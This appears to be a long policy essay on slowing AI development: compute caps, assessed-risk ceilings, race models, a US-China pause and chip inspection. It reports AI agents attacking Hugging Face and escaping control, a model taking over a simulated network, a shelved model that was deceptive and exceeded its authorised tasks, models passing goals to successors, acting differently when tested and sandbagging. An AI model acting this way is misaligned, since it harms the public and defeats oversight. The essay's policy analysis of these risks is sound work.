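The delayed run also starts with better methods. Suppose a 12-week run starts six weeks late, and algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, which is roughly their present rate according to *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*. Algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient during the delay, so the run could reach the same level in about nine weeks and finish three weeks late instead of six. New chips would shorten the run further. If the first dangerous model is a later one, its date depends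 mostly on research that the delay hardly slowed.

Lifland thinks that 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. Real companies improve their models in jumps, and if researchers were waiting for this particular model to speed up their work, a late start would delay them more. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* treats progress as one continuous training run, which probably understates how much cuts in compute would slow it. Its estimates also rely on a poll of AI researchers for how much software progress depends on experiments. The exact number of days is therefore unreliable, but there is good reason to expect far less than six weeks.

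These figures also don't measure safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop someone from stealing its next model, the delay could be worth much more than three days of slower progress.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

A government could try to limit the danger from AI directly, rather than using chips or dates as proxies for it. The AI Futures Project proposes that several outside groups estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. Each company would have to keep the groups' average estimate below a ceiling, such as 1 percent a month.

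A ceiling of 1 percent a month on the risk of catastrophe is very high. If three companies each stayed at it for 17 months, the combined probability of catastrophe would be 40 percent. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that rate. Even so, the AI Futures Project thought that companies might struggle to stay below the ceiling if AI were improving very quickly.

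Assessors would need to know almost everything an employee knows, including the company's security, its plans for the next model and any sign that a model had misbehaved. Companies could try to persuade or pressure the assessors, or train models to appear safer than they are. But this rule rewards precautions that a compute cap does not. For example, if a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, the company could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing that model. Under a compute cap, the company might just carry on more slowly.

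### Delayed release and limits on training

Delaying a model's release limits who can use it. An inspector can easily check whether a product is on sale, but must also look for private access by business partners and for a new model sold as a minor update. The delay gives banks and software makers time to prepare for misuse. It does little to limit the company's own use of the model, and the model that carried out most of the July attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release.

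Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a limit on pretraining instead. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, and a lower score usually goes with a more capable model. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but show how a company could cheat. A model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and data. Companies could also keep improving models after pretraining, and Larsen and colleagues think this alone could plausibly be enough to automate AI research.

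### Why an adjustable speed limit may be best

A government that sets any of these limits won't know how dangerous stronger AI will be, and the companies may know more than it does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask which rule works best in that position. They distinguish *learning by doing*, in which people scale up a technology and see what happens, from *learning by waiting*, in which they keep it at its present scale while they learn more. Learning by doing is risky because, in their model, nobody can reverse the scaling, but people who wait go without the benefits of scaling in the meantime.

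Suppose a company can make an advance now or in a year, and there are two years left to count. There is a 60 percent chance that the advance benefits society by 10 a year, and a 40 percent chance that it costs society 30 a year. Waiting will reveal which. If the company goes ahead now, society's expected result is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 a year

or −12 over the two years. If the company waits and goes ahead only after good news, society can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6.

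But suppose the company receives the whole benefit and suffers only a tenth of the harm. By going ahead now it can expect

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 a year

or 9.6 over two years, which is more than the 6 it can expect from waiting. It will therefore go ahead unless someone stops it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator decides how far it would scale the technology by each date if it were in charge, and forbids the company to go further. It revises the limit as it learns more, and the company pays nothing if it stays below the limit. In the example, the regulator would forbid the advance this year and allow it next year if the news was good.

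They prove that no other rule guarantees society a better result in the worst case. The proof has two parts:

1. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. No rule could then do better than the regulator's own choice, so no rule can guarantee more than that.
2. The speed limit always achieves at least that much. If the company goes as fast as it may, it follows the regulator's choice. If it goes slower, it does so because it expects to gain from caution, and since it worries less about harm than society does, society can expect to gain from the caution too.

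A tax offers no such guarantee, because a company that expected a large enough prize would pay the tax and go ahead. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later have reason to replace. This matters because a company that expected the regulator to replace a rule might change its behaviour to influence the next one.

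Their model has one company, no foreign rival and a regulator that can enforce any limit. It also assumes that a company certain of harm would want to stop. A company that profited from harmful AI would still have to obey the limit, but it wouldn't hold back further when it learned something bad. Learning by doing doesn't help if the first sign of harm is a catastrophe that nobody survives. The theorem doesn't specify how fast AI development should go. In June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, since stronger models had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

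The result does favour limits that a government can change over a pause of fixed length. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that nobody can predict when extra time will matter most. The essay's version on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a hard cap on research compute to address sudden dangers. Below that cap, a tax that rises with the amount of compute used would address broader harms that society needs time to adapt to. A cap on single training runs would make evasion harder. The essay also proposes a separate tax on deploying AI above a certain capability level, to address mass unemployment.

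### Two delays in 2026

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, which means getting AI to behave as people intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company also adopted the 14-day waiting period, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

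Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's figure of 2 to 3 days, because a company can lose a valuable commercial lead while dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Verified compute records would be better evidence than either guess.

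OpenAI's delay came at a different stage, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, having planned to release it in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Customers never got that model, but in November OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that took over the Zero Energy network in every attempt. Shelving one model may well have protected customers from its faults, but it can't have slowed OpenAI's progress by much.

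### Risk-based rules or compute caps?

Amodei would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. In most of its recent work, the AI Futures Project argues for capping compute first. Both want to slow AI, but they disagree about which kind of rule would still work when companies want to go faster.

Risk-based rules are better in principle because they can be strict when models are dangerous and loose when they aren't. In the summer, the AI Futures Project described them as its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that they would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run well.

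Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against starting with *safety cases*, which are companies' arguments that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. Westover thinks that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve, and they might approve dangerous models. A rule that blocks only dangerous models could also act too late, because nobody would find out whether it worked until the danger was close. And thieves could steal a company's new algorithms even if the company never used them to build a dangerous model.

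Compute caps need less judgment about danger, though inspectors would still argue over which computing jobs count as capability research. Caps also slow a careful company as much as a careless one. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows companies immediately and a waiting period matters more later.

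For the next year or two, the case for caps seems stronger, because an auditor can already count chips, whereas two competent assessors could still disagree tenfold about the chance of catastrophe. But Westover's argument is about present methods of measuring danger. If researchers develop reliable ones, caps would needlessly slow safe work along with dangerous work.

### Do chips pile up during a pause?

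A common objection is that slowing AI development now only makes it faster later, because companies keep buying chips and finding better algorithms during a pause and can use them all at once when it ends. This unused potential is called an *overhang*. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI development and then resume in a worse position, but thinks adjusting its speed makes more sense.

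Larsen and colleagues accept that almost every method creates some overhang. A compute cap leaves chips that a company could switch back to capability research. A perplexity limit leaves unused algorithms, which rivals might steal. A waiting period leaves the company with a stronger model that it isn't yet using for research.

A company might be using 64 of its 100 chips for capability research when the government caps that share at 20 percent. If its chip total then quadruples in a year, it will end the year with 80 chips on capability research. Lifting the cap all at once would let it return to 64 percent, or 256 chips. If the government instead raised the cap by four percentage points a month, the return to 64 percent would take 11 months.

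According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on training compute causes rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if those companies can catch up most of the way to where they would have been. Even then, Larsen and colleagues argue, a pause does harm only if the danger from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained. The concern about rapid catch-up is therefore strongest against a short pause that ends on a fixed date without any lasting safety improvement, and much weaker against a cap that the government lifts gradually.

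### Who has the authority, and could they abuse it?

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation, though some of its proposals might need approval from Congress. A reader commenting on the project's blog thought this far too optimistic. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industry in emergencies, but Congress wrote it to increase factory production, and nobody has used it to slow a technology. Even with a legal basis, an agency would normally have to publish a draft rule, answer public comments and issue a final version, which often takes 12 to 24 months. Companies could then sue, and a single judge could suspend the rule.

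If the reader is right, a government that waits for a clear warning before writing its rule may finish it a year or two too late. New legislation would provide a firmer basis, and Amodei has proposed an outline for it. Companies could start keeping verified records of compute before Congress acts. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish these records first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in financial reports, where a false statement would carry real liability. Lawmakers would then have a tested method to copy, but a voluntary system can't bind a company that refuses to take part.

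A government with the power to slow AI companies could also use it against those it dislikes. This danger is greatest with risk ceilings, because an official could pressure the assessors and nobody could prove that their judgment was biased. A compute cap leaves less room for such abuse because it applies the same percentage to every company. A company might still bribe an inspector to ignore forbidden work, but the AI Futures Project thinks investigators would catch that more easily than a biased assessment, since whether the chips did the work is a matter of fact.

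Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release and internal use of models, with a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He would still rather the government make those judgments than leave each company to weigh the public's risk against its own profits.

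## Can one company or country slow down without being overtaken?

A company that slows down alone gives up some of its chance of winning the market, while the danger from its rivals continues. Each company therefore has reason to go faster than it wants the whole industry to go, and countries face the same problem. Whether any of them can slow down without being overtaken depends on how quickly the others could catch up and whether they would slow down too.

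### Why companies race towards something they fear

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety while trying to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In the model, if there are enough competitors, the companies keep racing even when each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

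Suppose AGI is worth 10 to whichever of two companies builds it first, but has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of them 30. Even a company that was sure to win could expect only

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6

so both would be better off if nobody built it. But if one company is going ahead anyway, the other can expect −12 from staying out. If it joins in with an even chance of winning, it can expect

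0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −9

and so it joins. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, companies in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The expected loss from catastrophe is 12 whether or not the second company joins, so it doesn't affect that company's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the AGI race has this structure, so each side acts mainly out of fear of coming second. But the expected loss is the same either way only if joining the race doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

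*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each company's speed adds to the danger. Three racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same research share for all three, chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent. They go faster without the rule because each bears only part of the danger it adds, and because speed improves its odds of winning. Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize. However, Gan chose how strongly speed affects the odds of winning so that the companies would race at the assumed pace. The model is therefore better evidence about why companies race than about how fast they will go.

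The effect of one company slowing down is less clear. In Gan's model, the company's rivals slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because they expect competitors to slow down if a company can convincingly commit to caution. Such a commitment is hard to make without records that outsiders can check.

On 29 September 2026, the chip designer Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects that it won't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

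### When would companies slow down by themselves?

Fear of a shared disaster can sometimes restrain companies without government help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing AI while safety research and preparation advance at a steady speed. When the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race, or they can advance capability only as fast as safety.

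Suppose racing makes a company's profits grow by 30 percent a year, but a racing rival cuts that growth by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as AI does in a race, and that the risk of catastrophe is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety.

- If both race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year, and if both pace, by 5 percent. They are better off racing if the hazard is below 5 percent a year.
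- If the leader slows down alone, its growth falls by 15 points. A temporary slowdown is worth that only if the hazard is above 15 percent a year.

Pacing can't last below 5 percent, and a race at full speed can't last above 15 percent because the leader would rather slow down. In between, each company will race or pace depending on which it expects the other to do, so the obstacle to pacing is a lack of trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would race whatever it expected the other to do.

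These percentages are invented, but they show how much danger companies might accept if they cared only about profit. A risk of disaster just under 5 percent a year adds up to a 39 percent chance over ten years.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company that can use a new model internally for months before anyone else learns of it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing can therefore continue only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

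### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

A country whose AI is six months behind has the capability the leader had six months ago. If the leader stopped today, the follower might still need more than six months to catch up. This *catch-up time* depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

Suppose the leading country is 60 points ahead and both countries gain 10 points a month, so the follower is six months behind. Of the follower's 10 points, 2 come from its own research and 8 from copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower's gains from copying shrink in proportion to the remaining gap. After six months the follower is still 19 points behind, and it needs another six months to catch up.

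*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same figures of six and twelve months, which are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan calculates that copying must provide 81 percent of the follower's progress at first to fit these figures, but nobody has measured this share. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in 6 months, and one with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

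In Gan's scenario, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely while using only 0.86 percent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it used 0.5 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. But a leader that is barely ahead has almost no time to respond if the follower speeds up.

### How limits at home can raise the risk worldwide

A rule that makes one country's AI safer can make the world less safe if it lets a careless rival catch up at a dangerous moment. Gan simulated several rules for the leading country while the follower raced. The middle column covers the case where the danger from both countries ends when either completes the takeoff period, perhaps because its AI can then protect the world. The last column covers the case where each country's AI stays dangerous until that country completes its own takeoff period.

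| Leading country's policy | Catastrophe, if danger ends with the first to finish | Catastrophe, if both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with compute moved to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute given to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Waiting period before a new model does AI research | 87% | 97% |
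| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

The leader's own risk falls from 75 to 68 percent with the waiting period and to 65 percent with the ceiling. But both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and its less careful development adds to the total risk. A compute cap spreads the delay over the whole takeoff period, which is a reason to prefer caps to waiting periods when a foreign rival is racing, even if the two work about equally well domestically.

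The last column shows the risk of relying on any of these rules alone. If the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes, a year's pause by the leader barely helps. If the follower also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk with a pause would fall from 94 to 47 percent. Sharing safety research with a rival could therefore be in the leader's own interest.

### Export controls and model security

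A leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which limits China's own research. Better security at AI companies makes it harder for followers to steal their methods and models.

In Gan's scenario, halving the follower's rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the risk of catastrophe falls from 29 percent to 18 percent with less copying and to 24 percent with slower research growth. Security looks more valuable than chip restrictions here mainly because Gan's follower copies so much. But halving copying may be harder than restricting chips, since rivals can learn from published papers and released models without stealing anything.

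A shortage of chips does seem to be holding China back. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind America's, and that Chinese companies were short of compute because of export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone.

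But a country that tries to hold back its rival may make the rival more determined to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recommends that the United States improve safety, both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race that everyone could lose.

### How long could a joint pause last?

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month joint pause with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent, if the danger ends once the first country finishes. But either country could secretly continue developing AI.

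Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the two end up racing. The agreement then has to meet two conditions:

1. Cheating must not pay. If the other country finds out in time with probability p, a cheater can expect 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p). This is no more than 2.5 if p is at least 32 percent.
2. Monitoring must be worth its cost. If inspectors would discover cheating at a rate of m per month, monitoring costs each country 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

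The chance of discovering the cheating within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With the most monitoring the countries will pay for, this chance reaches 32 percent after 6.9 months, so the agreement works only while a cheater would need at least that long to catch up.

The time the follower would need to catch up shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret project that starts later goes faster. It falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating exceeds the benefit of cooperation.

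The table shows how the date changes under other assumptions. All the dates are scenario values because Gan made up the payoffs and the cost of monitoring.

| Change to the example | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Responding to cheating takes two months | month 10.9 |
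| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | month 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never begins |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never begins |

Matched safety research makes cooperation less dangerous, so each country has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring. With half-price monitoring, the agreement holds until too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up.

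Deterrence is weaker than it sounds because, with the least monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The example also treats being overtaken as decisive, even though Gan's leader would still finish first if it restarted on schedule. The payoffs assume a race far less deadly than the race in the rest of the scenario. If a race carried the full 80 percent risk, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to cheating, and the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The dates are therefore sensitive to these assumptions and less reliable than the reason an agreement weakens, which is that a growing stock of chips gives each side less time to respond.

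### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, a detailed scenario for a deal between the United States and China. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the two governments delay *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, the countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centres that each side could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of these chips. Companies would keep training stronger models, within a limit that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of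 top human experts and use those AIs to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

That pause would last about five years, much longer than Gan's example allows. But Gan assumes that a cheater can secretly use all its compute, and under Plan A it would have only the 1.5 percent that inspectors had missed. If the speed of research varies with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the cheater's own research would run at about 12 percent of its normal speed. In the 60-point example, catching up would take about 26 months instead of 12, even if copying were as easy as before. The hidden stock also couldn't grow much if inspectors tracked every new chip. Controlling the chip supply could thus slow a cheater's progress or nearly stop it.

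The plan still has a time limit. Astral Codex Ten notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Someone using hidden chips might build a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade, and better algorithms would eventually make this possible in much smaller data centres.

The plan would be politically difficult, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios in *First look* that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. One reader doubted that politicians would come to see AI and China as a single problem by 2028, and thought that a government frightened enough to make such a deal would probably also take over the AI companies. Others objected that the plan would create a "global panopticon", but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects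 this charge. The plan covers specialised chips that companies buy by the thousand, and the charge would be stronger if it covered personal computers.

### A treaty against premature superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI drafted a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop AI progress, potentially for decades, before AI could automate its own research.

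The draft limits training by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover new models trained at that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

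A limit on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, then in two years a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would take 10^26 FLOP to train today. The draft therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence. This ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, since a researcher can develop an idea without a data centre. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

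One proposal for slowing AI development estimates that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China alone might last a couple of years. The proposal therefore calls for the two countries to lead a worldwide coalition, with sanctions for those who stay out and action to disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. It concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

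Plan A and the treaty draft differ mainly over whether people could safely use AI as capable as top human experts. The AI Futures Project thinks people could control such AI in guarded data centres and have it do safety research. Scher and colleagues fear that AI able to automate AI research would improve too quickly for anyone to control.

### How could inspectors check compliance?

Any agreement to slow down depends on inspectors being able to find the chips and determine what they are being used for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to monitor. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

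It is harder to tell whether a data centre is serving customers or training a new model. One method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, because chips that train a model together have to share very large updates, while a chatbot's answers are small. An update for a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) is about a trillion bytes, which would take 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. But developers have found ways to train with much less communication, and nobody knows how well these would work for frontier models.

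Inspectors could also attach devices to a data centre's cables and record a digital fingerprint of everything that goes in or out. They would then pick jobs at random and have the operator rerun them on a separate machine. If the results didn't match the fingerprints, the operator would have to explain why. If inspectors checked one job in a thousand, an operator who ran 3,000 undeclared jobs would have a 5 percent chance of escaping notice.

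Each side would worry that such checks might expose its customers' data and its companies' secret methods. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a computer ran an approved program without revealing the program's secrets, but producing one still takes vastly more computing than running the program. Engineers also have no proven way to recognise every disguised form of training. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology for Plan A to take one or two years to develop. If Gan is right about the value of cheap monitoring, governments have good reason to fund that work before they reach an agreement.

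### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but the talks stalled. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a new dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the governments to exchange technical advice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, and to keep arms control and export controls out of the dialogue. They also recommended that each delegation include technical experts as well as senior officials.

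When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026).

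An incident channel between two countries could be useful if an attack like the one on Hugging Face crossed a border. The country whose AI had escaped could warn the other and explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. The channel wouldn't slow AI development in either country, but officials who had used it might find it easier to negotiate a slowdown.

Wider efforts are weaker still. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General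 António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

### Would China agree to slow down?

China could plausibly agree to slow down, according to Astral Codex Ten, because its leaders have the same reasons as America's to fear losing control of AI and are also behind, so an enforced tie would be better for them than losing. Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). On that evidence, Washington might be at least as hard to persuade as Beijing.

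Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the paper on growth and existential risk with Trammell, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024, in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes. He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could leave them permanently behind. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also considers traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI, though it proposes other forms of cooperation.

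How long an agreement would last depends largely on what the United States offers. A simple pause would preserve America's lead, so China would gain less from it than from a tie. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts until month 18.9 if each country expects half of the control that comes from winning a race. It lasts only until month 10.8 if the leader expects 55 percent, because the follower has more reason to cheat, and until month 25.7 if the leader expects 45 percent. Plan A would give China something closer to a tie, but American leaders would have to give up an advantage they have spent years protecting with export controls.

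The leaders' public statements are weak evidence either way, because leaders can make them without giving anything up. A trial in which each country let the other's inspectors count the chips in one of its data centres would be much more informative.

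## What should be watched, and would it give warning in time?

Economic statistics will be little help to a government deciding when to slow AI down. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in a year when most executives surveyed had noticed no effect of AI on employment or productivity.

Earlier warning could come from tests of dangerous capabilities, the length of the tasks AI can complete, the share of AI research that AI does, companies' use of compute, and incident reports.

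### Testing for dangerous capabilities

AI companies test their own models for skills such as hacking, and outside organisations such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute also test many of these models. These tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they quickly become too easy. Once a model takes over a simulated network in every attempt, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, the same test can't show whether the next model is better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR is also finding capabilities harder to measure.

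A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR raised this concern about Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary on the site PulseAugur. The problem is worst in tests of behaviour, where a model may decline to cheat only because it suspects that someone is watching. Tests of skill are less affected, since a model that breaks into a simulated network has the skill whether or not it knew the network was simulated.

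A company that wanted to avoid a restriction could train its model to do badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks assessors could probably catch this by training the model further on the same kind of task, to bring out any hidden ability. They could also have AI auditors search the company's research records for signs of such training.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures a model's *time horizon*. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has the model try each task six times. METR expects a model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these people are more like new hires than experienced staff, because they start each task without background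 knowledge of the project.

Time horizons have grown exponentially. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days since 2023. By then the best models were nearing the limit of the tests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added longer and more open-ended tasks.

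The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But errors in the times recorded for humans could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI has about as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Models' horizons therefore rose from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

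Companies' own data suggest that AI is much less reliable in real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference (running finished models). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with an extrapolation of METR's chart, which gave the best models in September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability. That was 133 times Naam's estimate for real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

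Naam acknowledges the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15 percent were, a model would have to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, so its horizon would look very short. But other evidence also suggests that AI is weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

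Hacking is more like METR's well-specified tasks than like most office work, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. A model could therefore become excellent at hacking while still being poor at most office work.

### How much warning would that give?

If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time to spare is

warning time = d × log₂(T/L) − R

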